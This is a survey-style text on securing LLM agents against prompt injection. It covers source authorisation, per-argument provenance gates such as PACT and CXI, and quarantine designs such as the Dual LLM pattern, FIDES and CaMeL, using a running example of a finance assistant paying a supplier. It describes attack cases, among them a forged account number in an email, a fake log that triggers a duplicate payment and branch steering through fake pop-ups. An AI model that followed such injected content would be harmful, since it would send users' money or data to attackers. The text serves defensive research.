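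In the May documentation, public projects automatically get a minimum level of "approved", and private ones get no filter. The documentation also adds refusal labels, which lower an item to "none", and projects must switch reactions on. The filter was still in place in late July 2026, when GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, listed the default reactions, which count only if they come from owners, members or collaborators. By then GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* also assigned each workflow run an integrity level based on its policy, which could help a later reader decide how far to trust text that the agent wrote.

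### Following a recipe from a website

Users often delegate authority without saying exactly how much. Someone who tells a cooking assistant to "follow the recipe from this website" wants a stranger's text to direct the assistant, at least for cooking. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this request to distinguish legitimate instructions from attacks.

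*Source authorisation* concerns where an action's instructions came from. For an action aₜ at step t, a function I returns the inputs that served as instructions, and a function L returns the sources of each input. The action violates source authorisation if any of those sources is outside S_auth,t, the set of users and system processes that the system has authenticated at that time.

*Action alignment* means that an action serves the objective in the user's request. A function Hₐ returns 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Siu and colleagues present all three functions as ideals that real systems can only approximate, for instance by using a model as a judge.

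The recipe's instruction to "bake at 350°F" comes from a website that nobody has authenticated, so source authorisation alone would forbid it. But baking serves the user's objective. Siu and colleagues therefore accept an unauthenticated source if the action is aligned:

s ∈ S_auth,t or Hₐ = 1

The same page might also contain the sentence "use payment method ending in 9876". Siu and colleagues consider it a violation to obey this while ordering the ingredients, because only the user should choose how to pay. They also say the purchase itself aligns with the user's objective, so Hₐ = 1.

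Their full definition of a secure action nevertheless allows it. The definition requires both that Hₐ = 1 and that every source satisfies the rule above. Any action that meets the first requirement also meets the second, so the source condition rejects no additional actions (A ∧ (B ∨ A) is equivalent to A). The definition also limits where data may flow, but a limit strict enough to keep the website's text out of the order would also keep out the ingredients.

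The example works if authority depends on the decision. By asking for the recipe, the user lets the website determine the ingredients, the quantities and the oven temperature, but not the payment card. An order is then acceptable only if each part of it comes from a source with authority over that part. (Checking the parts separately takes some machinery of its own.)

How far the user's delegation goes remains unclear. In another of the paper's examples, the recipe recommends a particular brand of pan and the assistant adds one to the shopping cart. Siu and colleagues count this as unauthorised spending, which seems right. The case of an expensive ingredient is less clear, because the user asked for the ingredients. The assistant could ask the user about anything over a certain price.

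Siu and colleagues cite results from AgentDojo to support their emphasis on alignment. Two defences that check whether inputs or tool calls fit the task cut successful attacks by 86% and 88%, while marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request cut them by 28% at most. But AgentDojo's attacks give the agent a separate task, which alignment checks are well suited to detecting. The fraudulent supplier payment would pass such a check, because the employee asked the assistant to pay that supplier.

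### What a signature proves

Suppose the email about the new account carries a valid digital signature from the supplier. The signature shows that someone with the supplier's key signed exactly those words. The supplier might still lack permission to change the company's records, and the account number might still be wrong, for example because the supplier's own bookkeeper signed a false one.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, build this distinction into a gate. In their example, an agent must decide whether to pay a $100 expense claim. The gate accepts a proof if its signed statements refer to this exact claim and action, are recent enough, and come from signers who include a group that the policy names as sufficient. Genuine signatures from anyone else do not authorize the payment. The gate cannot independently check the facts, so it can accept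 a proof that supports a false claim.

The researchers tested how models respond to such credentials. Each task had two versions with identical visible text. In one, a hidden record supported the claim, and in the other it didn't. The researchers then compared an unsigned claim with one from an authenticated source that had delegated authority. The study covered 24 tasks, and two models passed its validity checks:

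| Model | Increase in choosing the action when the claim was false |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 33.3 to 37.5 percentage points |

The credential made both models much more likely to act on a claim they couldn't check. The increase was similar whether the claim was true or false, which is expected because the study gave the models no way to tell the difference.

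It doesn't show which part of the credential had this effect, because the claim gained a verified identity and delegated authority together. A model might reasonably act on the authority and ignore the identity. In a later study with 60 tasks and three models, Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the two by adding a verified identity without any authority. When the claim was false, Claude never chose the action, with or without the identity, and Llama 4 Maverick chose it 98.3% of the time either way, so neither model left much room for an effect. Nemotron's rate fell from 50.0% to 0% when the identity was added, the opposite of what one would expect if identity alone had produced the earlier increase.

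Nemotron's result is hard to interpret, though, because control metadata that conferred no authority led it to choose the action 83.3% of the time. The model may have been reacting to the format of the extra text as much as to its meaning.

The gate gave more predictable results. When the proof was invalid, Nemotron still requested the action in 52.1% of trials and Llama in 54.2%, but the gate carried out none of the requests. Code that rejects invalid proofs will always block these requests, however a model reacts to a credential.

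### Sources of equal rank

A gate also needs a rule for when sources with the same authority disagree. Suppose the two records employees enter different account numbers for the same supplier. If the gate accepts the latest entry, an attacker who takes over either employee's account can choose the number just by making the last entry.

On GitHub, one maintainer's thumbs-down overrides another's thumbs-up. Under this rule, the supplier payment would go to neither account until someone resolved the conflict. This is a sensible default when a wrong payment costs more than a late one, but it lets one careless person or hijacked login hold up every payment.

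A company can also require several people to agree. Zhu and colleagues define the *authority cut* of an action as the size of the smallest group whose signatures are enough to authorise it:

κ(x) = min |Q|, over all groups Q that may authorise action x

If any one employee can sign, the cut is 1, and an attacker needs one stolen key. If any two of three must sign, the cut is 2. The number is reliable only if the signers are independent. Two employees who share a password provide one key between them, and two who both copied the number from the same forged email haven't confirmed anything. (Independent sources matter for stored memories too.)

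Requiring signers to agree can also block legitimate actions. In one of Zhu and colleagues' studies, Claude used the protected action in only 0.8% of cases with a true claim when the policy required two signers out of three. A company with such a rule would need someone to settle cases that don't reach a quorum. This would naturally be whoever gave the signers their authority, such as the finance director, as long as the director's decision goes through the same certified procedure as everyone else's.

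## Checking authority for each part of an action

The finance assistant's payment call includes a payee, an amount and an account number. Under the company's rules, the supplier may set the amount but not the account. A gate that checks the call only as a whole can't apply those rules. If it blocks every call containing text from the supplier, the company can't pay invoices. If it allows them, anyone who can send an invoice can also choose the account.

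Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, give a short proof of this. A user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. In a legitimate run, the recipient comes from the user and the body from the page, while in an attack both come from the page. A gate with a single rule for emails that contain outside text must treat the two runs alike, so it either blocks the legitimate email or lets the attacker's through. A gate that checks the recipient and the body separately allows the legitimate email and blocks the attacker's.

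Fan and colleagues classify FIDES as a whole-call defence. That fits the basic planner, which puts the same label on every argument. But the full version of FIDES labels each argument separately, and Costa and colleagues describe a policy that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message. The newer designs offer a systematic way to write such rules for many tools.

### How PACT works

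PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts) is the monitor that Fan and colleagues built. Every value v in the agent's run carries a tag with three parts:

π(v) = ⟨O(v), τ(v), B(v)⟩

For a value v, O(v) is the set of sources that contributed to it, τ(v) is its trust level, and B(v) contains any outstanding checks. The trust levels, from highest to lowest, are trusted constants, the user's instructions, output from internal tools, and outside content. When the agent combines values, the result keeps all their sources and outstanding checks and takes the lowest trust level among them, much as under the join rule.

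Each tool has a contract that gives every argument a role. The role determines which sources may fill it:

| Role | Typical arguments | Default requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipients, web addresses, file paths, accounts | At least the user's level |
| Command | Shell commands, queries that change data | The user's level or higher, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Passwords, access tokens | Trusted constants only |
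| Content | Message bodies, summaries, reports | May come from outside |
| Selector | Filters, object identifiers | Depends on the tool |
| Control | Modes, overwrite switches | A cautious default |

Just before the tool runs, PACT tests each argument:

- Its trust level must reach the contract's minimum, τ(v) ≥ τ_min.
- None of its sources may be on the argument's forbidden list F, so O(v) ∩ F = ∅.
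- Someone must have completed every outstanding check.

If any argument fails, PACT normally blocks the whole call. The fraudster's account number fails because an account is a target and the number came from outside. The amount also came from outside, but the company can write a contract that allows outside amounts.

The default rules would also reject the correct account number. A number from the supplier register has the level of an internal tool's output, which is below the user's. To accept it, the company would have to raise the register's level or lower the minimum for accounts. If it lowered the minimum, it could use the forbidden list to exclude other internal sources.

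Contracts come in four levels of precision. At L0, PACT treats the whole call as one unit. At L1, it applies one trust threshold to every argument of a given kind of tool. L2 also considers each argument's role. L3 also lets a trusted procedure issue a certificate for an argument that has failed a test. The certificate lists the failed test, the roles it covers and the highest trust level it can confer. For example, if an employee confirmed the supplier's new account by telephone, the procedure could certify the number, but only for the account argument. The email would remain in the number's list of sources.

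### PACT against whole-call defences

Fan and colleagues first tested PACT on 17 cases with correct provenance supplied, and it made no mistakes. Their reimplementation of FIDES blocked three of nine harmless actions and missed five of eight attacks, while their version of CaMeL stopped every attack but blocked six harmless actions. PACT's security stayed at 100% at all four contract levels, and the share of harmless tasks it allowed rose from 8.3% at L0 to 58.3% at L1 and 100% at L2. The researchers designed these cases around the distinction that PACT draws, so a perfect score mainly confirms that the mechanism works as intended.

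AgentDojo is a harder test because PACT had to infer both the contracts and the provenance. The table gives the percentage of 97 ordinary tasks completed:

| Model | No defence | FIDES | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6 | 19.6 | 11.3 | 18.6 |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8 | 59.8 | 29.9 | 45.4 |
| Qwen-max | 46.4 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4 | 48.5 | 28.9 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8 | 55.7 | 30.9 | 46.4 |

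With every model, PACT completed more tasks than CaMeL but fewer than FIDES. The security results are much less informative because there were only 27 attacks, and the undefended agents resisted 24 to 26 of them. PACT stopped all 27 with three models. For Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, the paper gives both 96.3% and 100%, a difference of one attack.

A larger test used InjecAgent, where most single-action attacks had got past Muruaga's delegation design. PACT blocked all 1,598 attack calls, as did CaMeL.

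### Trusted values that the user didn't choose

An argument can come from a trusted source and still be wrong. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to their manager. The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is trusted, so a check on provenance alone accepts the address.

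The IntentFlow system compares argument values in a tool call with what the user asked for. A model turns the request into a list of authorised recipients, file paths and so on, using a directory that maps phrases such as "my manager" to addresses. Any argument that determines whom or what the call reaches must then match an entry on the list or appear in the request.

IntentFlow blocked all 50 attacks that used a wrong value from trusted material, while a provenance check blocked none. IntentFlow also allowed all 50 matching harmless tasks. But the researchers supplied correct lists of the user's intentions, and they didn't run PACT itself. The rule also counts any fragment of the request as authorised, so a request that mentions manager@company.com would also authorise ager@company.com.

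*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also derives permissions from the user's request, and model-generated text can't widen them. The researchers removed parts of PACE, compared the resulting versions on 1,167 paired cases, and found that the check on effects accounted for most of the security gain. The tested version could restore a call that another check had blocked, so PACE's full guarantee doesn't automatically apply to those results.

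Some requests don't name a target. Louck and colleagues give the example "add one dependency", which leaves the agent to choose a software package. A contract that accepted targets only from the user would make this task impossible, so the company has to say which outside source may supply the name. A publisher with a legitimate entry in that source can still try to sway the choice.

### Fields, effects and the call itself

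*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) separates three permissions that a tool call may need: authority for its important fields, authority for the effect of any payload the tool will interpret, and authority for the call to happen at all. Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI) blocks the call unless all three apply to exactly the same action.

CXI sorts what the agent handles into a few categories:

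- *Trusted state* includes the user's objective, the policy, and official registers and approvals.
- *Writable context* is anything an outsider can write or influence.
- A *protected field* selects, authorises or sets the details of an action, such as its recipient or approval status.
- A *typed release* is a value from writable context that trusted code has validated for one particular field.
- *Opaque data* is text copied from writable context into a place where the tool treats it as inert. If another agent reads it later, it counts as writable context again.

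Suppose the log from an automated software test names the file where the test failed. Trusted code can check the file path and release it for use only in the field that specifies which file to edit. The log can't determine which tool the agent uses or whether the edit is approved. The agent may still quote the log in a comment as opaque data. An isolated model can propose values for release, but trusted code must validate them.

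Exact-effect authorisation deals with payloads such as a patch, which is a set of changes to a program's code. CXI works out what the patch would do to a particular version of the project and authorises that result. The authorisation does not cover applying the same patch to a different version. For SQL, the language of database commands, the authorisation covers the parsed statement, its parameters, the role that runs it and the data it may write.

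The permission for the call itself is a *capability* that the agent can use only once. It covers the call's timing, order, budget and any retries.

### The payment in six steps

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice, and the company's CXI policy protects the payee, the amount and the account number. The gate would admit the payment as follows:

1. It converts the proposed payment into a standard record, the *action manifest*. The manifest fixes the payment's details, the policy version and the current state of the supplier register.
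2. It checks each protected field. The payee comes from the employee's request. The amount comes from the invoice, so trusted code checks it against the purchase order and releases it for the amount field only. An account number from the register is trusted state. A number from the email has no release, so the gate would stop here.
3. It checks the effect of anything the bank will interpret. A single payment has only simple values, but a file of payments would need authorisation for the exact transfers it would cause.
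4. It checks that there is a capability for this payment. Here the employee's request justifies one payment of one invoice.
5. It uses up the capability in a ledger, which returns a *lease*, a permit to carry out this manifest.
6. It runs the payment tool with the lease.

Changing the payment after the checks would change the manifest, so the lease would no longer match it. A second attempt to pay the invoice would fail because the capability would already have been used.

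### What the unfinished episodes cost

Santos-Grueiro ran 720 AgentDojo episodes and observed no unauthorised field, effect or call reaching a tool in the protected runs. Agents completed 199 of the 720 episodes safely, but this fraction isn't CXI's completion rate, because the episodes cover six test conditions and only some of those used exact-effect authorisation. The gate issued 204 leases under the conditions that did.

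The test on code repositories is easier to interpret. It also had no observed escapes, and its 400 episodes ended as follows:

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Safe completion | 231 |
| The system couldn't parse the model's output | 73 |
| The output parsed, but the agent got no authorisation for its effect | 61 |
| The gate authorised the action and the tool ran it, but the task failed | 35 |

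CXI needs a precise description of each action, so a task fails if CXI can't parse the model's output, even if the intended action was right. The 61 episodes without authorisation, about 15% of the total, are the closest measure of how many tasks fail because of the authority check. However, some of those refusals may have been correct, and there is no completion rate for the same agents without the gate. In the 35 failures where the actions ran, the agent did the wrong thing but was authorised to do it.

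An escape is an action that runs without the authority the policy requires. The gate exists to refuse such actions, so zero escapes is good evidence that the code works and that the tested tools had no way round the gate. But if a policy authorised too much, the harmful actions it allowed wouldn't count as escapes.

In adversarial tests, models reached through a provider's interface proposed unauthorised fields, which the gate needed to stop, in 85 of 400 cases. A prompt explaining the field policy reduced this to 0 of 400. For open-weight models, a similar prompt reduced the number of cases from 196 to 67 out of 300.

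### A log that triggers a retry

After the assistant has made a correct payment, it might read a log entry with a false report that the payment failed and should be sent again. Every argument of the second payment would be correct. PACT doesn't cover this case, because it checks arguments and the attack changes only whether the assistant makes the call. CXI blocks the second payment unless the assistant has a fresh capability, which the log entry can't supply.

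Santos-Grueiro tested the ledger with ten kinds of fault and 29 attempts to use a capability. The ledger rejected 19 attempts, identified two as repeats of an earlier request, and allowed no duplicates. *AID-Guard* (2026) proposes a similar rule, under which an exact retry returns the original permission instead of creating a new one.

Sometimes the payment has failed, so the company needs a reliable way to find out, such as asking the bank, and a policy that lets the bank's answer authorise another attempt. The bank's system also has to recognise repeated requests, because if the connection drops just after the assistant sends a payment, the ledger won't show whether the money moved.

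A company's standing instruction to pay invoices as they arrive raises the same problem, because text from outside the company must be able to start a payment. Trusted code could match each invoice to an open purchase order and then give the agent permission to make one payment.

### An argument that is both content and command

An argument called "query" may be harmless search text in one tool and a command to delete records in another. PACT uses each tool's contract to determine the argument's role and treats unclear cases cautiously, which can block ordinary work. Even when the role is correct, a single rule for it can be too simple. A patch written in response to a bug report has to draw on the report. Barring outside text from the patch would therefore make the task impossible, but allowing it would let an attacker write code.

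Checking the effect is more useful here. IntentFlow ran 24 of 34 attacks on database queries without its SQL checks and none with them. CXI's check on patches rejects changes to forbidden files, hidden installation scripts and attempts to disable automated tests. Someone still has to write these checks, and a patch with a subtle security flaw could pass them all.

Ordinary content is harder to check because it may have no machine-readable effect. In IntentFlow's main test, 24 of 200 attacks succeeded, and all 24 changed an email subject, an event description or the contents of a file. The assistant could send a fraudster's account number to a colleague in an otherwise legitimate email. PACT would allow the number as content, and the colleague might then update the register with it.

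### The right value for an unauthorised reason

The supplier register in an earlier example held two accounts, and an email asked the company to use the second. That account's number comes from the register, a trusted source. PACT's formal rules assume that a value's tag lists everything that contributed to it, which could include the email. But PACT's automatic version searches earlier tool results for the number, finds it in the register and uses the register's tag. If the contract allows account numbers from the register, the payment goes through.

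CXI takes into account what influenced the choice of a value as well as where its text came from. The strictest version generates each protected field separately, from a prompt containing only trusted state and values released for that field, so the model chooses an account without seeing the email. If the register doesn't show which account is current, the safe course is to ask an employee.

This version requires control over the software that runs the model. When the model runs on a provider's servers, the host program can control what it sends for each field, but it can't verify what happens inside. CXI's published tests on such models used archived proposals. The gate let no unauthorised selection through, but this doesn't show that nothing else affected the model's choice.

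### Missing and mistaken contracts

Both designs reject input when a rule is missing. PACT blocks an argument without a specification at L2, and CXI rejects any field that nobody has classified. A new tool therefore won't work properly until someone writes its contract. Neither design protects a tool that the agent can reach without going through the gate, such as a second payment service or a command line with access to the bank.

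A wrong contract is more dangerous than a missing one because the gate will enforce it. Fan and colleagues tested this by changing the roles in their contracts. With half of the roles randomly wrong and some backup policies in place, PACT kept 88% security and 72% utility. When they labelled every target as content, security fell to 40%. A consistent mistake, such as treating all account fields as ordinary text, does far more damage than scattered ones. The backup policies also didn't help when a contract gave a tool's output too much trust.

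Automatic contract writing isn't yet reliable enough for payments. PACT's pipeline assigned arguments the correct role 87.1% of the time on 20 real tools, and inferred provenance correctly 77.4% of the time. Ameur and colleagues tested their own method on 150 arguments from other companies' software. It missed 25.9% of the arguments that decide whom or what a call reaches, and these would have skipped the strict check.

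### Who writes the policies

Writing contracts by hand is manageable in small systems. Fan and colleagues spent 75 minutes setting up 15 tools for a week-long trial, in which PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of 267 harmless calls. CXI requires more work: its policies for 24 sinks classified 149 fields and came with 141 validator tests. An audit produced 18 findings, nine of them serious, including approvals based on ordinary text and payloads that nobody had marked as having an effect. Santos-Grueiro reports that none remained as a blocker in the final set, but a company with less expertise would probably make similar mistakes.

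Someone also has to maintain the records behind the policies. IntentFlow relies on a hand-written directory of names and web addresses. In a test based on AgentDojo, it rejected five of 20 harmless tasks because a name in the directory led to a different address from the one the task needed. In another test, it completed only 14 of 30 harmless requests. That rose to 28 when a simulated user, who never made a mistake, could confirm uncertain cases.

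*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 14 policy layers in commercial agent systems. Eleven had rules fixed before the agent ran, and such rules tend to go out of date as developers add tools. Five relied on the model to follow the policy. Developers' policies can run as code, but those written by end users usually depend on the model following them. Employees who know what each supplier is allowed to change may therefore have no reliable way to enforce those limits.

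Language models could translate those employees' instructions into code. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use a model to draft formal rules from written policies and tool descriptions, and a critic to review the rules. These rules covered substantially more of the written policy than an earlier hand-coded version did. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that existing systems typically leave this translation to a model call that nobody validates.

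The mistakes can be hard to see. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model asked to write policies in a single attempt got wrong 62.5% of the policies meant to forbid something. Some compiled without errors but forbade nothing. *ActGov* (2026) adds a program that searches for any case where a drafted policy would break a stated security rule, and accepts the policy only if there is none. People still have to state the rules, so if nobody writes down that suppliers can't change their own account details, the search won't detect that a policy lets them.

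Policies that are too strict tend to get corrected because employees complain when the assistant won't pay an invoice, but a policy that is too loose may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. A company should therefore test that its gate blocks the payments it should block, and repeat those tests whenever a tool, a field or a person's responsibilities change. For the finance assistant, the most important test is a payment that is correct in every detail except that the account number came from an email.

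## Quarantining low-authority content

A gate acts at the last moment, after the model has read the supplier's email and decided what to do. *Quarantine* acts earlier, by keeping content away from the part of the agent that chooses actions. A company could treat the supplier's email in three ways:

- *Exclusion*: the agent never sees the email. GitHub's minimum integrity level works like this.
- *Isolation*: a model without tools reads the email, and the model that chooses actions sees only a name standing for the result.
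- *Deferral*: the email waits until someone with the right authority endorses it.

Excluding low-authority content is safest, but an assistant that never sees outside email can't report that a supplier has changed banks. Most research is on isolation, which would let an agent use a stranger's text without following instructions in it.

### The Dual LLM pattern

In a blog post, Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant between two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools. The quarantined model has no tools and does all the reading of outside text. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and carries material between the models. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, it goes like this:

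1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and call it $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores the text under that name, without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

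An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary, but it never reaches a model that can call a tool. Willison allowed one exception, when the quarantined model only has to pick from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and show it to the privileged model.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and any later feature that lets quarantined text into the privileged model's prompt undoes the protection. An attacker can also bypass the quarantine by tricking the user into copying text. A summary might include instructions to paste an encoded string into a website, or the attacker might persuade the user to paste hostile text into the assistant as if it were a request.

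Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, built a system on the same division and proved a result about it. In their *f*-secure design, a planner writes one structured step at a time, naming a tool or model and its input. For example, if the user wants a summary of an external file, the first step reads the file. Because the file is untrusted, a security monitor blocks any request from the planner to see its contents. The planner can still write a second step that passes a reference to the file to a fresh model for summarising. The planner can see results from trusted sources.

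Wu and colleagues prove that untrusted content can't influence the sequence of steps in this design. The proof treats the models as black boxes, so it doesn't depend on how well they resist injections. Costa and colleagues object that the working version still lets untrusted content affect the plan implicitly. One likely route is that an attacker writes a file that makes a step fail, which causes the system to prompt the planner for another step.

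### A correctly typed account number

Suppose the finance assistant follows the Dual LLM pattern, and an employee asks it to pay a supplier's invoice using the bank details in the supplier's last email. The privileged model plans to fetch the email, have the quarantined model extract the account number, and make the payment. The controller checks that the extracted value has the right type, which here means eight digits.

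If an email gives a fraudster's eight-digit account number for a payment, the money goes to the fraudster even though the planner never reads the email, the steps run in the planned order and the number passes the type check. The email doesn't need to contain an injection, because the quarantined model only has to report the number it finds.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025), the paper that introduced CaMeL, identified this flaw. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document using the address in some meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can have the document sent elsewhere. Willison accepted the criticism and explained the remedy in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

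CaMeL's planner turns the user's request into a complete program, written in restricted Python, before any outside data arrives. A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only alter the value of a variable, and the tags are meant to control what happens to that value. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. For example, an account number taken from an email inherits the email's tag. If the policy accepts only accounts from the supplier register, the interpreter blocks a payment to that account.

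Isolation without tags also fails to protect secrets. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives machine-checked results for a plan in which a quarantined model drafts a reply to an email with access to the user's private notes. Without tags, an injection in the email can make the model quote the notes in the reply, and the plan sends it. If data is tagged, the draft counts as private because one of its inputs was private, and a monitor refuses to send it. An attacker who can see the refused request and its arguments in an error message still learns about the notes, but showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless.

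### Using a variable without reading it

FIDES, the full system from Costa and colleagues' paper, works step by step instead of writing a whole program in advance. Their basic planner added every email to the conversation, which made every later payment untrusted. FIDES prevents this by hiding the untrusted parts of each tool result:

1. The mailbox tool returns the emails as structured data, with a label on each field.
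2. FIDES compares each field's label ℓ with the conversation's label ℓ_c. If ℓ ⊑ ℓ_c, the planner sees the field.
3. Otherwise, FIDES stores the field and its label under a new name, such as #read_emails_0, and shows the planner only the name.
4. The conversation keeps its old label, because no untrusted text has entered it.
5. When the planner uses the name in a tool call, FIDES substitutes the stored content and its label, and then checks the policy.

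A trusted tool call can have an untrusted argument. Suppose the user wants to send a colleague a summary of three emails. The planner reads the emails into a variable, passes it to an isolated model to summarise, and passes the variable holding the summary to the messaging tool. The emails don't influence the choice of tool or recipient. However, one of them could still make the isolated model produce an empty summary, so a company that can't accept this also needs a policy on the message.

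The planner can also inspect a variable. This puts the full content into the conversation and changes the label to match, so the policy will probably block any payment the planner attempts afterwards.

### Releasing a constrained answer

Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the hidden text. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner asks the isolated model whether any of them does and specifies a yes-or-no answer, which is enforced by constrained decoding, a method that stops a model from producing anything outside a given format. The planner reads the answer and, if it is yes, makes a second query that extracts the date, time and participants into another variable. It passes this variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

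FIDES adds each answer's type to the answer's label. The types are ordered by how much information they can carry, with Booleans (yes or no) at the bottom, then choices from a list, then free text. A policy can let a Boolean from an untrusted email influence a consequential action, but not free text from the same email.

An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice among eight carries three. Together, k such answers can carry k log₂ n bits. An eight-digit account number has 10⁸ possible values, or about 26.6 bits, so 27 yes-or-no answers would be enough to reveal one. The join of two Boolean types is still Boolean, so the type label doesn't show how many answers were combined, and a policy would have to limit the number of questions separately.

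The number of bits limits how much an attacker can tell the planner, but it is a poor measure of the possible damage. "Has the supplier confirmed the new account?" takes one bit to answer, and a false "yes" could release the whole payment. A long summary shown to an employee carries far more bits but moves no money by itself. In the earlier example, the fraudster's account number went from the email to the payment tool as a variable, so the planner received no information about it. Before releasing an answer, a company should assume that the attacker chooses it and check that the plan does something acceptable for every possible answer.

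*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit such answers when an agent operates a computer through its screen. The planner writes a plan with all its branches before seeing anything. While the plan runs, an isolated vision model answers questions such as whether there is a cookie banner and where to click on it. An attacker can put a fake cookie pop-up inside an advertisement. The vision model reports the pop-up's position, and the agent clicks on it and arrives at the attacker's website without departing from the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. Tags help less here than with payments, because a policy can't check what a click will do from its coordinates alone.

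### Tasks that isolation rules out

Costa and colleagues divide tasks by whether the right actions depend on data the agent has yet to read. Let D be the set of possible starting states of the stored data, and let S(d) be the set of action sequences, including the final answer, that complete the task from state d. A task is *data-independent* if some sequence works for every state:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

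Otherwise it is *data-dependent*. (For their examples to fit this definition, forwarding "the text of the latest email" has to count as the same action whatever the email says.)

Forwarding an email is data-independent. So is summarising it and sending the summary, although this takes an isolated model. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do list" is data-dependent, because the list determines which tools the agent needs. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's ordinary tasks by hand, with these results in percent:

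| Kind of task | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent, no isolated model needed | 47.5 | 0.0 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| Data-independent, with an isolated model | 47.5 | 90.0 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| Data-dependent | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

A planner that only passes variables along can't reliably do the tasks in the last row. CaMeL can do some of them because its program can contain branches. For instance, it could pay an invoice that matches the purchase order and refer any other invoice to the finance manager. This only works when the planner can list the possibilities before it reads the data.

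Such lists can get long. Foerster and colleagues' plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four for CaMeL on AgentDojo. A typical run left about half of the plan unused. With this design, agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

A list of branches doesn't help when the steps themselves come from the untrusted text. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which strict isolation forbids. The user has delegated decisions to the file's author, as the cook did to the recipe website. The agent can do the task only if someone endorses the file, or if the planner reads it and a gate limits what the planner may do next.

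### What FIDES achieved

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo with one of the benchmark's strongest standard attacks. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With suitable policies, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's scoring still counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and judged none to be real. Across all planners, the cases they discounted included attacks that changed the wording of a text without changing the agent's actions. Such changes might still matter to a company if the text was a report about a supplier.

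The zero also results partly from how the researchers assigned labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels matched the attacks in the test. A real company has to label its data without knowing where the next attack will come from. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions but let the agent see the amounts, which counted as trusted. The agent changed the password because one amount was large. This broke no policy, even though anyone who can send the customer money can choose the amount.

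Since the policies alone stopped the attacks, the benefit of hiding data shows up in the work the agent can still do. The figures below are percentages of ordinary tasks completed with GPT-4o:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic planner, policies enforced | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, policies enforced | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

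FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the basic planner under the same policies, averaged over the four sets. With o1, a reasoning model, the advantage was 16 points. FIDES did worse than the basic planner on the travel tasks because the policies let many travel tools run after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding the text helped little, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

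Costa and colleagues also switched off the policy checks to measure how much hiding alone reduces performance. The loss was 23.7 points with GPT-4o and 6.3% with o1, which is the figure they list among their main findings. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the planner's lack of skill with variables, and it should shrink as models improve. The tested version of FIDES didn't include constrained decoding, so these results don't show how typed answers perform in practice.

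### CaMeL in later tests

The CaMeL paper claims that its system "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Later tests support the security claim but show a greater loss of completed tasks. In Fan and colleagues' comparison with PACT, CaMeL completed far fewer ordinary tasks than an undefended agent. *ToolFence* (2026) adapted the official implementation for AgentDojo and found it significantly slower than defences that rely on prompts or filters.

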